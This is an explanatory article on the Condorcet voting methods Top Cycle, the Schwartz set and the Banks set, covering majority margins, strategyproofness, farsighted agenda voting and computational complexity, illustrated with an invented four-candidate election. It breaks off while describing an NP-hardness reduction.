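# Top Cycle, the Banks set and Split Cycle: how they choose winners and why they can leave more than one

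## From ranked ballots to majority margins

Many voting rules use ranked ballots, on which each voter lists the candidates from best to worst. These rules differ in how they count the ballots. Instant runoff voting, which several US cities use, removes the candidate with the fewest first places, moves those ballots to their next choice, and repeats. Condorcet methods, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about voting in 1785, compare the candidates two at a time, as if each pair had its own election.

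Governments do not currently use Condorcet methods to elect anyone. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) mentions several private organisations that do, along with more than 30,000 polls on the Condorcet Internet Voting Service website. The usual objection is that comparing candidates in pairs sometimes produces no clear winner, so a Condorcet method needs a backup plan, which can get complicated. All of these plans start from the same tallies of pairwise comparisons.

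### Counting the pairs

To find the margin of x over y, we count the voters who prefer x to y and subtract those who prefer y to x. If 7 voters put x higher and 3 put y higher, the margin of x over y is 4 and the margin of y over x is −4. When the margin of x over y is positive, x beats y, written x→y.

Election 1 is an invented example with four candidates and 42 voters. DBAC stands for a ballot that ranks D first, then B, then A, then C.

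| Ballot | DBAC | ACBD | CBAD | DCAB | BADC | DACB | CADB | BACD | DCBA | ADBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

To compare A with C, we look only at the order of those two candidates on each ballot. A ranks above C on 27 ballots, namely DBAC (9 voters), ACBD (6), BADC (5), DACB (4), BACD (2) and ADBC (1). The other 15 voters rank C above A, so A beats C by a margin of 27 − 15 = 12. We calculate the margins for the other five pairs the same way.

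| Pair | Voters for the winner | Voters for the loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→C | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| D→C | 26 | 16 | 10 |
| C→B | 25 | 17 | 8 |
| D→B | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| B→A | 23 | 19 | 4 |
| A→D | 22 | 20 | 2 |

If n voters all rank every candidate and k of them prefer the loser of a pairwise comparison, the margin is n − 2k, so every margin is even when n is even and odd when n is odd. This can be used to check a hand count, since an odd margin among 42 complete ballots means that somebody has miscounted.

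The majority graph has one point per candidate and an arrow from x to y whenever x beats y. For Election 1, it has the six arrows in the first column of the table. If no pair is tied, as here, every two points have an arrow between them and the graph is a majority tournament, like the results of a sports league in which everybody plays everybody once and no match is drawn. The margin graph is the same diagram with the margin written on each arrow, so unlike the majority graph, it distinguishes A's 27–15 win over C from A's 22–20 win over D.

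Voters often leave candidates off their ballots, and whoever runs the election has to decide beforehand what a blank means. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Stable Voting*, treat the unranked candidates as tied with each other below all the ranked ones, and FairVote, a US group that campaigns for ranked ballots, does the same in its own analyses. A blank can also be read as expressing no preference at all, which gives different margins. Once ballots can contain ties, the odd-or-even check no longer works. The size of a win can also be measured by counting only the winner's supporters, and this can rank wins differently than margins do. Suppose that 51 voters rank A above B and 49 rank B above A, while 50 rank X above Y and the other 50 are indifferent between them. A's win is bigger by supporters, 51 to 50, but X's win is bigger by margin, 50 to 2. Holliday and Pacuit defend using margins.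 On complete ballots both measures put the wins in the same order.

### Condorcet winners and majority cycles

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head. There can be at most one, since two of them would have to beat each other. In practice there usually is one. Holliday and Pacuit found a Condorcet winner in all 149 US instant-runoff elections in FairVote's database, as of July 2021, that had enough public data to check. Instant runoff elected that candidate in 148 of them. The exception was the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, where Andy Montroll beat each rival head-to-head but lost the office to Bob Kiss. Voters in these elections might have filled in their ballots differently under another rule.

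Condorcet winners are less common with random ballots. Matthew Harrison-Trainor collects the known figures in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020), for a model in which each voter is equally likely to cast any ranking. With a very large number of voters, the probability of a Condorcet winner is about 91% for three candidates, 82% for four and 51% for ten. Without ties, six of the eight possible majority graphs on three candidates have a Condorcet winner, so the probability would be 75% if all eight were equally likely. The 91% is higher because each voter's own ranking has no cycles, which makes a majority cycle less likely.

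Election 1 has no Condorcet winner. A loses to B, B loses to C and D, C loses to A and D, and D loses to A. D comes closest, losing only to A, by 22 to 20. If two of the five BADC voters had ranked D above A, D would have beaten everyone. Instead, there is a cycle in which D beats B, B beats A, and A beats D.

This is a majority cycle: a circle of candidates in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Election 1 contains three of them:

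- A→C→B→A
- A→D→B→A
- A→D→C→B→A

No voter has circular preferences. The circle appears because a different majority supports each arrow: 22 voters rank A above D, a different set of 24 rank D above B, and another set of 23 rank B above A.

Cycles occur in real ballots. In the 2007 Glasgow City Council election for the Govan ward, which had eleven candidates, Stephen Dornan beat John Flanagan by 602 votes, Flanagan beat Allison Hunter by 86, and Hunter beat Dornan by 21. Each of the three also beat the other eight candidates. The ward was filling four seats, but Holliday and Pacuit calculate that if these ballots had been used to elect a single winner, instant runoff would have picked Hunter, while a runoff between the top two would have picked Flanagan.

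### Why some ties are unavoidable

In voting theory, a voting method takes any collection of ballots and returns a set of one or more winners. If there is only one, that candidate is elected. If there are several, they are tied, and a further step, such as a lottery or a second vote, has to choose among them.

The three ballots abc, bca and cab show that we can't expect a good method always to return a single winner. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so every margin in the cycle is 1.

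We now require the voting rule to satisfy two fairness conditions. Anonymity means that the result does not depend on which voter cast which ballot. Neutrality means that if the candidates are renamed on every ballot, the winners are renamed in the same way. Renaming a as b, b as c, and c as a on the three ballots turns abc into bca, bca into cab, and cab into abc. The result is the same three ballots, each now cast by a different voter.

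Suppose a is a winner. By neutrality, b must be a winner after the renaming. By anonymity, the renamed pile has the same winners as the original, so b was already a winner. By the same argument, c is a winner too. If we start from b or c, the other two follow in the same way. At least one candidate must win, so all three do.

No voting method can satisfy anonymity and neutrality and also pick a single winner every time. Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, count this among the most basic facts of voting theory. It is true even with two candidates, if half the voters prefer each.

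Symmetry in the ballots forces the tie, so it is natural to set symmetric elections aside. An election is uniquely weighted if no pair is tied and no two pairs have the same margin. Election 1 is uniquely weighted, with margins of 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Any renaming of the candidates that preserves the margin graph must send each arrow to an arrow with the same margin. When all the margins differ, each arrow must go to itself, so every candidate keeps their own name. The argument that tied a, b and c therefore does not apply. A method can still pick more than one winner in a uniquely weighted election. Theorists call a method quasi-resolute if it always picks a single winner in these elections.

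Small committees often fail the condition. With four candidates there are six margins, all odd or all even, and the smallest six different positive margins are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. No margin can exceed the number of voters, so a uniquely weighted election with four candidates needs at least 11 voters.

Ties between margins are rare when there are sufficiently many voters, as Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) note in *The River Method*, and Harrison-Trainor explains why. Each voter adds +1 or −1 to each margin, so by the central limit theorem the margins together approach a bell-shaped (multivariate normal) distribution whose width grows with the square root of the number of voters. As the distribution widens, the margins can take more values, and the probability that two of them are equal goes to zero.

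The chance that some margin is zero or that two margins have the same size falls slowly as the number of voters grows. In the random model with four candidates and 10,000 voters, any two particular margins have the same size a little over 1% of the time. There are fifteen pairs of margins, and any of the six margins could also be zero, so at least one such tie occurs in roughly one election in five. With a million voters, this falls to about one in fifty. Ties are less likely in real electorates, which usually lean one way or the other on each pair of candidates, so that the differences between margins grow in proportion to the number of voters. The main exception is unanimity. If every voter ranks both x and y above z, the margins of x over z and y over z both equal the number of voters.

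### Which graphs can come from ballots

Election 1 was built backwards from its margin graph, and two theorems show that such an election is possible.

The older one is due to David McGarvey. In *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953), he showed that simple majority decision can produce any pattern of group preference, so every majority graph, however many cycles it has, comes from some set of ballots. His proof needs at most m(m − 1) voters for m candidates, as Saharon Shelah notes in *What majority decisions are possible*. For four candidates, that is 12 voters.

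Bernard Debord extended the result to margins in *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées* (1987). If the arrows of a majority graph are labelled with positive whole numbers that are all even, or all odd with no pair tied, then some set of complete rankings has exactly this margin graph. This is the odd-or-even rule from the hand count. If voters may rank candidates as equal, any positive whole numbers can be margins.

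The 42 ballots come from the construction in the proof. It starts with a fixed order of the candidates, here A, B, C, D. For each arrow x→y with margin 2, it adds two ballots. One ranks x first and y second, followed by the remaining candidates in the fixed order. The other ranks the remaining candidates first, in reverse order, followed by x and then y. For A→C these are ACBD and DBAC. Both rank A above C, which gives the margin of 2. They rank every other pair in opposite orders, so together they add nothing to any other margin. A margin of 12 takes six copies of each ballot.

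| Arrow | Margin | Pair at the top | Pair at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→C | 12 | 6 ACBD | 6 DBAC |
| D→C | 10 | 5 DCAB | 5 BADC |
| C→B | 8 | 4 CBAD | 4 DACB |
| D→B | 6 | 3 DBAC | 3 CADB |
| B→A | 4 | 2 BACD | 2 DCBA |
| A→D | 2 | 1 ADBC | 1 CBAD |

DBAC appears twice, with 6 voters and 3 voters, which gives the 9 DBAC voters in Election 1. CBAD also appears twice, with 4 and 1, which gives 5. The total is 42 because the recipe uses as many ballots as the sum of the margins. Using only one ballot of each kind per arrow gives McGarvey's 12 voters and the same six arrows, each with a margin of 2.

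Odd margins need one more step. Suppose the six arrows should have margins of 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. We start with a single ballot, ABCD, and work out the margins that the other ballots must add. ABCD already gives A one vote over C, so the others must add 10 to bring A→C to 11. It also ranks C above D, so they must add 10 to bring D→C to 9. The remaining four arrows need 8, 6, 4 and 0. The margins they must add are all even, so the recipe can produce them with 38 ballots, which makes 39 with ABCD.

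Harrison-Trainor also shows that, for any majority tournament and any strict ordering of its arrows from strongest to weakest, the probability of getting exactly that arrangement in the random model stays above some fixed positive number however large the electorate becomes. So the arrangement in Election 1, with A→C as the strongest win and A→D as the weakest, does not become vanishingly rare as voters are added.

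Top Cycle, the Banks set and Split Cycle are Condorcet methods, so they all choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. They differ in how they handle cycles. Top Cycle and the Banks set use only the majority graph, while Split Cycle also uses the sizes of the margins. Each can choose more than one winner, even in a uniquely weighted election, where no symmetry forces a tie, but the number of winners varies by method.

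## Finding the Top Cycle

In the Govan ward, Dornan, Flanagan and Hunter beat one another in a circle, but each of them beat all eight other candidates. However we choose among these three, it is hard to see why any of the eight should win. Top Cycle is a voting method based on this idea.

A non-empty set of candidates is dominating if every member beats everyone outside the set. In Govan, Dornan, Flanagan and Hunter form a dominating set. So do all eleven candidates together, since nobody is outside. An election can have several dominating sets, but of any two, one always lies inside the other. If neither did, the first would have a member x missing from the second, and the second would have a member y missing from the first, so x and y would each have to beat the other, which is impossible. There is therefore exactly one smallest dominating set, called the Smith set. In Govan it is Dornan,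 Flanagan and Hunter, who beat one another in a circle, so if we drop one or two of them, a dropped candidate beats somebody who is left.

Top Cycle elects exactly the Smith set. A method satisfies the Smith criterion if all its winners belong to the Smith set. A Condorcet winner beats everyone else and so makes up the Smith set alone, which means that any method satisfying the criterion elects that candidate. The Banks set and Split Cycle also satisfy the criterion, so neither ever elects more candidates than Top Cycle.

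Theorists reinvented the method several times. *Characterizing the top cycle via strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2023) lists its names as the Good set, the Smith set, weak closure maximality and GETCHA. The statistician I. J. Good defined it for political platforms in *A Note on Condorcet Sets* (1971), developing a suggestion by C. J. Goetz. His proof that the set is unique is sound, but his proof that it exists has a gap. He removes candidates one at a time, assuming there is always someone left to remove who beats nobody else. One of his diagrams is a counterexample. It has two cycles of three, with everyone in the first beating everyone in the second, so all six candidates beat somebody. The theorem is still true, because a finite election has finitely many dominating sets and one must be the smallest.

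The Top Cycle's usual name, the Smith set, comes from John H. Smith, although his paper *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973) is mainly about methods that give points for places on the ballot. His condition applied to every dominating set, not just the smallest. The political theorist Thomas Schwartz named the set GETCHA in 1986.

### Growing the set

The first procedure starts with one certain winner and adds the others.

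1. Give each candidate one point for every rival they beat and half a point for every tie. Start the set with a candidate who has the highest score.
2. Add everyone outside the set who beats or ties a member.
3. Repeat step 2 until nobody outside beats or ties a member.

The first candidate must be in the Smith set, because its members outscore everyone else. A member gets a full point from each candidate outside the Smith set. An outsider gets nothing from the members and at most one point from each of the other outsiders, so its total is at least one point lower. Each candidate added later must also be in the Smith set, because members of the Smith set beat everyone outside it. When the procedure stops, every candidate in the resulting set beats every candidate outside it, so the set is dominating, and it contains no unnecessary candidates.

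In Election 1, A and D have two points each, while B and C have one each. We start with A. B beats A, so B joins the set. C and D both beat B, so they join too, and all four candidates win.

The scores also give a quick way to find the Smith set. Among m candidates, the k with the highest scores share k(k − 1)/2 points from the pairs among themselves and can get at most k(m − k) points from their pairs with the others. They reach this maximum only if each of them beats every candidate outside the group. The Smith set is therefore the top k candidates for the smallest k at which their total score equals k(k − 1)/2 + k(m − k).

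| k | Highest scores in Election 1 | Total | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 6 |

### Following the arrows

The second procedure tests one candidate at a time. It starts from that candidate and follows the arrows of the majority graph as far as they go, crossing ties in either direction. The candidate is a Top Cycle winner if these paths reach every other candidate.

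Election 1 has the cycle A→D→C→B→A, which includes all four candidates. Each candidate can reach the other three by following the cycle, so all four win. When no pairs are tied and there is more than one winner, some cycle always includes all the winners, which explains the method's name.

Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein prove in *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets* that the path test always gives the Smith set. Every member of the Smith set beats every outsider, so no path leads from an outsider to a member, and outsiders fail the test. To see that every member passes, let b be any candidate and consider the set of candidates who can reach b, including b. Nobody outside this set beats or ties anyone in it, or they could reach b too. The set is therefore dominating and contains the whole Smith set, so every member of the Smith set can reach b.

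Once we know one winner, we can find the rest by following the arrows backwards, because the other winners are exactly the candidates who can reach that winner. This looks at each pair only a few times, so the running time grows with the square of the number of candidates. Testing every candidate separately takes longer, but even 100 candidates have only 4,950 pairs, and most of the work in a real election is counting the ballots.

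### Proving that a candidate wins or loses

A few of the pairwise results are enough to show a losing side why a candidate is among the winners. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) shows that in an election with m candidates and no tied pairs, every smallest proof uses exactly m − 1 results. The proof must contain a path from the winner to each of the other m − 1 candidates, so it needs at least one arrow into each of them. One arrow into each is enough if the arrows form a tree that starts at the winner.

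In Election 1, the results D→C, D→B and B→A prove that D belongs to the Top Cycle. D would remain a winner even if the other three results were reversed. The proof for Hunter in Govan needs ten of the 55 results: Hunter's wins over Dornan and the eight weaker candidates, and Dornan's win over Flanagan. Every winner's proof has the same length, so we cannot use length to choose among them.

Proving that a candidate loses can take more results. The proof needs a group that excludes the candidate and whose members beat everyone outside it. If the group has t members, this takes t(m − t) results. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, show that the shortest proof always uses either the Smith set or the group of everybody the loser cannot reach. In Govan, the Smith set proves that any of the eight losers loses with 3 × 8 = 24 results.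 For a candidate who lost to all ten others, those ten losses are enough. With eleven candidates, a proof never needs more than 30 results.

Finding all the winners can take many more comparisons than proving that one candidate wins. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2018) shows that any procedure needs a number of comparisons proportional to m² in the worst case, though fewer are enough if the Top Cycle is small. This makes little difference with ranked ballots, which supply all the results at once, but it matters when each comparison is expensive, as in Dey's example of testing drugs against each other.

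### When pairs are tied

Two candidates can tie if the number of voters is even. The Schwartz set, which Schwartz called GOCHA, is then an alternative to the Smith set. A set of candidates is undominated if no candidate outside it beats a member, so ties with outsiders are allowed. The Schwartz set consists of every candidate who belongs to an undominated set with no smaller undominated set inside it.

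The Smith and Schwartz sets can differ with only two ballots. If one voter submits abc and the other cab, then a beats b by 2 to 0, and the other two pairs are tied. To find the Smith set, we start with a, add c because c ties a, and add b because b ties c, which gives {a, b, c}. Nothing beats a or c, so {a} and {c} are both undominated sets. Any undominated set that includes b must also include a, so it is not minimal. The Schwartz set is therefore {a, c}.

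Election 1 also shows the difference if one of the five BADC voters ranks D above A. A and D then tie at 21 votes each, and no candidate beats D. The Schwartz set is D alone, but Top Cycle still elects all four candidates because A ties D, B beats A and C beats B.

Following arrows also identifies the Schwartz set, this time without crossing ties. Brandt and colleagues prove that a candidate belongs to this set if that candidate can reach everyone who can reach them. The Schwartz set always lies inside the Smith set, and the two are the same when no pair is tied, for example when an odd number of voters all submit complete rankings. Brandt and colleagues also show that the Schwartz set is harder to compute than the Smith set in a technical sense, although a computer can find either one quickly.

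The Schwartz set leaves fewer winners than the Top Cycle, and two well-known Condorcet methods, Schulze's method and ranked pairs, always choose from it. But Brandt and Lederer set it aside because it violates mild conditions on consistency and strategic voting. Large electorates rarely produce tied pairs, so the choice between the two sets mostly affects committees, which should make it before they vote.

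### Why false ballots do not help

Top Cycle is easy to compute, and a winner still wins if a candidate it beats joins the race. The winners also stay the same if voters change only how they rank the losers against each other. Its most distinctive advantage concerns strategic voting.

Voters can sometimes do better by submitting a false ballot. Suppose five voters use plurality voting, which elects whoever has the most first places, and a and c have two first places each while b has one. If b's supporter prefers c to a, falsely ranking c first turns a tie between a and c into a win for c. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a method always picks a single winner, each of three or more candidates can win, and false ballots never help, then the method must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter decides the result.

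Top Cycle escapes the theorem because it can return several winners. To say whether a false ballot helps, we then need to know when a voter prefers one set of winners to another. Brandt and Lederer use a definition that theorists attribute to Peter Fishburn. A voter prefers X to a different set Y if two things hold:

- The voter ranks everyone who is in X but not in Y above everyone in Y.
- The voter ranks everyone in X above everyone who is in Y but not in X.

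A voter with the ranking abc prefers {a} to {a, b}, and {a, b} to {b}. The voter has no preference between {a, c} and {b}, since the tie-break could elect either a or c. The definition suits a voter who knows that a chairperson will break the tie but does not know the chairperson's ranking.

In this sense, a voter never gains from a false ballot under Top Cycle. To see why, let H be the set of winners when a voter is honest and F the set when the same voter submits a false ballot, and suppose the voter prefers F to H.

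First suppose that F contains newcomers, candidates who are not in H. The voter honestly ranks the newcomers above everyone in H, so the false ballot cannot hurt H's members against them, and H's members still beat them. F's members beat everyone outside F, so F must include all of H. But then H is a dominating set smaller than F, which is impossible because no dominating set is smaller than F.

Now suppose F has no newcomers, so it is H with some candidates removed. The voter honestly ranks F's members above the removed candidates, so switching back to the honest ballot cannot hurt F's members against them. F was therefore already a dominating set under the honest ballot. This is again impossible, because F is smaller than H.

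Brandt and Lederer prove that Top Cycle is the only method that satisfies all of the following conditions, when any finite number of voters can take part and all of them rank every candidate without ties:

- **Pairwise:** the result depends only on the margins.
- **Homogeneity:** replacing each ballot with the same number of copies does not change the result.
- **Set non-imposition:** for every non-empty set of candidates, some collection of ballots makes exactly that set win.
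- **Strategyproofness:** no voter can use a false ballot to get a set of winners they prefer, in Fishburn's sense.

Set non-imposition requires a method to elect all the candidates at once in some elections, which is an odd requirement if the aim is to have few winners. A second theorem by Brandt and Lederer replaces it with neutrality and the weaker condition that every candidate can be the only winner. Under these conditions, a pairwise and homogeneous method is strategyproof only if it always elects a dominating set. Top Cycle elects the smallest dominating set, so no strategyproof method of this kind is more selective. The Banks set and Split Cycle can elect only part of the Smith set, so with five or more candidates, voters can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot under either method.

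The protection ends when a tie-break picks one winner. If everybody knows that ties go to the candidate who comes first alphabetically, Top Cycle and the tie-break together form a single-winner method, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it.

### Ignored margins and unanimous preferences

Because Top Cycle ignores the margins, D does no better than B in Election 1, even though D is two ballots away from beating everyone and B loses to both C and D. If those two ballots change, D goes from one of four winners to the only winner. Some methods therefore use the Smith set only to narrow the field and then apply a second rule.

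A more serious objection is that Top Cycle can elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. For example, adding a candidate d immediately below c on each of the ballots abc, bca and cab gives abcd, bcda and cdab.

| Pair | Voters for the winner | Voters for the loser |
|---|---|---|
| a→b | 2 | 1 |
| b→c | 2 | 1 |
| c→a | 2 | 1 |
| c→d | 3 | 0 |
| b→d | 2 | 1 |
| d→a | 2 | 1 |

The path d→a→b→c reaches every other candidate, so d is a Top Cycle winner even though all three voters prefer c to d. Economists say that c Pareto-dominates d.

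This can also happen when a committee votes on candidates in pairs and drops the loser each time. If b faces c first, b wins. Then a beats b, and d beats a. *Paradoxes of voting* (Fishburn, 1974) studied this paradox with randomly generated ballots.

Brandt and Lederer consider the flaw tolerable for two reasons. Pareto dominance becomes less likely as the number of voters grows, and most real elections have a Condorcet winner, whom nobody can Pareto-dominate. The second reason is better than the first. If 3,000 voters cast the three ballots above in equal numbers, except that ten of the cdab voters put d ahead of c, there is no longer any Pareto dominance, but d is still a Top Cycle winner after losing to c by 2,990 to 10.

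Removing every Pareto-dominated candidate before finding the Top Cycle fixes the unanimous case. In the three-voter example, this removes d and leaves a, b and c tied, as the symmetry of the ballots requires. Brandt and Lederer note that this version is still strategyproof. It is not pairwise, because margins alone do not determine whether a preference is unanimous. For example, a margin of 3 is unanimous among three voters but not among five. Finding the Top Cycle first and then removing the dominated candidates is not strategyproof.

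## Finding the Banks set

Top Cycle can elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival, unless we remove such candidates first. The Banks set uses the same majority graph but applies a stricter test, so it never elects them.

### Maximal chains

A chain is a set of candidates that majority preference ranks without a cycle. The top candidate beats all the others, the second beats everyone except the top one, and so on. In Election 1, A, D and C form a chain because A beats D and C, and D beats C. A, D and B do not, because they form a cycle. A single candidate also counts as a chain.

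A chain is maximal if adding any other candidate, at any position, would make it no longer a chain. The Banks set consists of the top candidates of all maximal chains.

To find the maximal chains of Election 1, we start with the largest groups. The four candidates contain a cycle. Among the groups of three, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} are cycles, while {A, C, D} and {B, C, D} are chains. Five of the six pairs lie inside one of these chains, so they are not maximal. The sixth pair, A and B, is a maximal chain because adding C or D creates a cycle.

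| Maximal chain | Top candidate |
|---|---|
| A over D over C | A |
| D over C over B | D |
| B over A | B |

The Banks set is therefore {A, B, D}. It excludes C because D beats both C and B, so D can go on top of the chain C over B.

B and C have one win each, yet only B is a Banks winner. B beats A, who beats both of the candidates who beat B. C loses to D and beats nobody who beats D. Counting wins can be very misleading. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (Brandt and Grundbacher, 2023) gives an example with 36 candidates in which the 27 Banks winners win 17 comparisons each and the other nine candidates win 19 each.

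To show that a candidate is a Banks winner, we only need to find a chain headed by that candidate such that no candidate beats every member. The chain need not be maximal, because any candidate added to it must go below the top. For B, the chain B over A is enough.

A Condorcet winner can join any chain at the top, so it heads every maximal chain and is the only Banks winner. A similar argument proves that the Banks set satisfies the Smith criterion. Suppose the top candidate of a maximal chain is outside the Smith set. It beats everyone else in the chain, and no outsider beats a member of the Smith set, so the whole chain is outside the Smith set. Any Smith set member then beats everyone in the chain and could join at the top, which contradicts maximality.

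We can also drop everyone outside the Smith set before looking for chains, because outsiders can only go below its members in a chain and so never change who is at the top. In the Govan ward this leaves the cycle of Dornan, Flanagan and Hunter. Each heads a chain of two, so all three are Banks winners.

### Covering and the uncovered set

C loses in Election 1 because D beats C and also beats B, the only candidate C beats. A candidate x covers y if x beats both y and everyone y beats. The uncovered set consists of the candidates nobody covers.

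Every Banks winner is in the uncovered set. If x covers y, then x beats y and everyone below y in any chain that y heads, so x can be added at the top. No chain headed by y is therefore maximal, so y is not a Banks winner.

This also explains why the Banks set never includes a Pareto-dominated candidate. Suppose every voter prefers c to d. Any voter who prefers d to a third candidate also prefers c to that candidate, so c beats d and everyone d beats, which means c covers d. In the ballots abcd, bcda and cdab, where Top Cycle elects all four candidates, the Banks set is {a, b, c}. It stays the same in the 3,000-voter version, where c's win over d is not quite unanimous, because the majority graph does not change.

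The political scientist Nicholas Miller discovered a quick test for covering. A candidate is in the uncovered set exactly when it can reach every other candidate by following at most two arrows. If x cannot reach y this way, then y beats x and everyone x beats, so y covers x. The test for Top Cycle is the same, except that the paths can have any length.

The number of paths of one or two arrows is easy to compute. We write the majority graph as a table of ones and zeros, with a one where the row candidate beats the column candidate, and add this table to its own square in the sense of matrix multiplication. Election 1 gives:

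| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |

The only zero means that C cannot reach D in two steps, so the uncovered set is {A, B, D}, the same as the Banks set. Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990) report in *The structure of the Banks set* that the two sets are the same whenever the Top Cycle has six or fewer members and no pair is tied. In nearly every real election, we can therefore find the Banks set by finding the Top Cycle and removing the covered candidates.

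With seven candidates the sets can differ. Consider this majority graph:

| Candidate | Beats |
|---|---|
| W | P, Q, R |
| X | W, P, Q, Y |
| Y | W, Q, R, Z |
| Z | W, R, P, X |
| P | Q, Y |
| Q | R, Z |
| R | P, X |

Every candidate is in the Top Cycle. X covers P, Y covers Q, and Z covers R, so the uncovered set is {W, X, Y, Z}. W is uncovered because it can reach X through R, Y through P, and Z through Q.

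However, W is not a Banks winner. W beats only P, Q and R, who form a cycle, so a chain headed by W can contain at most two of them. X beats W, P and Q, Y beats W, Q and R, and Z beats W, R and P. Whichever two the chain contains, one of X, Y and Z beats both of them and W, and so can be added at the top. The Banks set is {X, Y, Z}.

Now suppose that P beats R instead of losing to R. Then W, P, Q and R form a chain in that order, and X, Y and Z each lose to one of its members, so W becomes a Banks winner. The only changed result was between two losers, and such a change can never affect the winners under Top Cycle.

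### Farsighted voting on an agenda

The Banks set comes from asking which results a committee chair can bring about by choosing the order of the votes. The political scientist Jeffrey Banks answered this question in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (1985) for what he called the amendment procedure. The first two candidates on the agenda face each other, the survivor faces the third, and so on through the last candidate. He describes this as a generalisation of Robert's Rules, under which a committee votes on an amended bill against the original bill, then puts the survivor against the status quo.

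Banks assumed that voters know one another's preferences and work out where each vote would lead, so they sometimes vote against a candidate they like. This is called sophisticated voting.

Take Election 1 with the agenda D, C, B, A. If voters simply follow their rankings, D beats C and B, then loses to A. So A wins. Farsighted voters reason backwards from the final vote:

1. In the final vote, the survivor faces A. B would beat A, while C and D would lose to A.
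2. In the second vote, B faces C or D. Choosing B means that B will be elected, and choosing the other means that A will be. A majority of 23 to 19 prefers B to A, so B survives.
3. The first vote makes no difference, because B will beat whoever survives it.

B wins. If D is B's opponent in the second vote, 11 voters who rank D above B and B above A vote for B, because they know D would lose to A. The six ACBD voters switch from B to D, since this is their only chance of electing A. D's 24–18 majority over B becomes a 23–19 majority for B.

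Banks uses a shortcut from Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast to find the farsighted winner. We read the agenda backwards, starting a chain with the last candidate and adding each earlier one only if it beats everyone already in the chain. The candidate at the top of the final chain wins. With the agenda D, C, B, A, the chain starts with A, and B joins it. We skip C and D because both lose to A, so B wins.

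The shortcut leads to Banks's theorem, which states that the Banks set contains exactly the candidates who win under at least one agenda when voters are farsighted. When the shortcut finishes, no candidate beats everyone in the chain, so the top candidate is a Banks winner. Conversely, every Banks winner heads some maximal chain. If the agenda lists everybody else first and then that chain from top to bottom, the shortcut collects the whole chain and skips the rest, so the Banks winner wins.

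In Election 1, the result depends only on who is last on the agenda.

| Last on the agenda | Candidates who beat it | Farsighted winner |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B |
| B | C, D | D |
| C | A, D | A |
| D | A | A |

With farsighted voters, a candidate in last place on the agenda wins only if it is the Condorcet winner. When voters follow their rankings instead, last place is an advantage. C, who never wins with farsighted voters, then wins with the agenda D, A, B, C: A beats D, B beats A, and C beats B. Banks cites a result by Miller that, when voters follow their rankings, the chair can get any member of the Top Cycle elected, and no one else, by choosing the agenda. The Banks set is the corresponding set of possible winners for farsighted voters.

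Knowing everybody's preferences is a plausible assumption for a small committee but not for a public election. The Banks set also arises in other ways. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton study agendas that participants choose strategically, and find that the outcomes under this voting procedure correspond to the Banks set. In their informal account of chains, Miller, Grofman and Feld show that sincere voters can also reach the Banks set if they avoid cycling, which means that a new proposal has to beat every proposal it would replace, including the earlier ones. They describe this process as relying on memory, whereas farsighted voting relies on foresight.

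### Finding one winner

The shortcut finds a Banks winner without an agenda. We list the candidates in any order, start a chain with the first, and go through the others once, adding each candidate who beats everyone already in the chain. The last one added is a Banks winner. One pass is enough because chain members are never removed, so a candidate who loses to one of them can't join later.

In Election 1, alphabetical order makes B the winner, because B beats A but C and D do not. Reverse alphabetical order starts with D, skips C and B, and adds A, who wins.

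This procedure compares each pair of candidates at most once. Hudry (2004), in *A note on "Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize"*, pointed out that one can find a Banks winner in time proportional to the size of the majority graph.

Running the procedure with many random orders will usually find several winners. Every candidate it finds is in the Banks set, but a candidate it doesn't find might still win under an order we have not tried.

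### Testing a particular candidate

It is easy to prove that a candidate is not in the Banks set if another candidate covers them. Otherwise, we may have to examine every chain that the candidate could head. Woeginger (2003), in *Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize*, proved that deciding whether a given candidate is a Banks winner is NP-complete.

A problem is NP-complete if there is a quick way to check the evidence for a "yes", and a fast general solution would also solve every other problem whose evidence can be checked quickly. Here the evidence is a chain that nobody beats completely. Many of the other problems have resisted decades of work, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general solution exists. An NP-complete problem is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as all of these problems.

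The hard part is choosing the members of the chain. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2007), in *Recognizing Members of the Tournament Equilibrium Set is NP-hard*, give a simpler proof than Woeginger's. They start from a logic puzzle in which the task is to choose which letters are true so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause has three terms, such as "p or q or not r". They turn any such puzzle into a majority graph as follows.

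- There is a candidate d, whom we want to test, and one candidate for each term of each clause. d beats all the term candidates.
- Each clause has a guard, who beats d and all the term candidates except the three from that clause. A maximal chain headed by d must therefore include a term from every clause, or else a guard could join at the top.
- Between each clause and the next there is a separator, with a guard of its own, so the chain must also include every separator.
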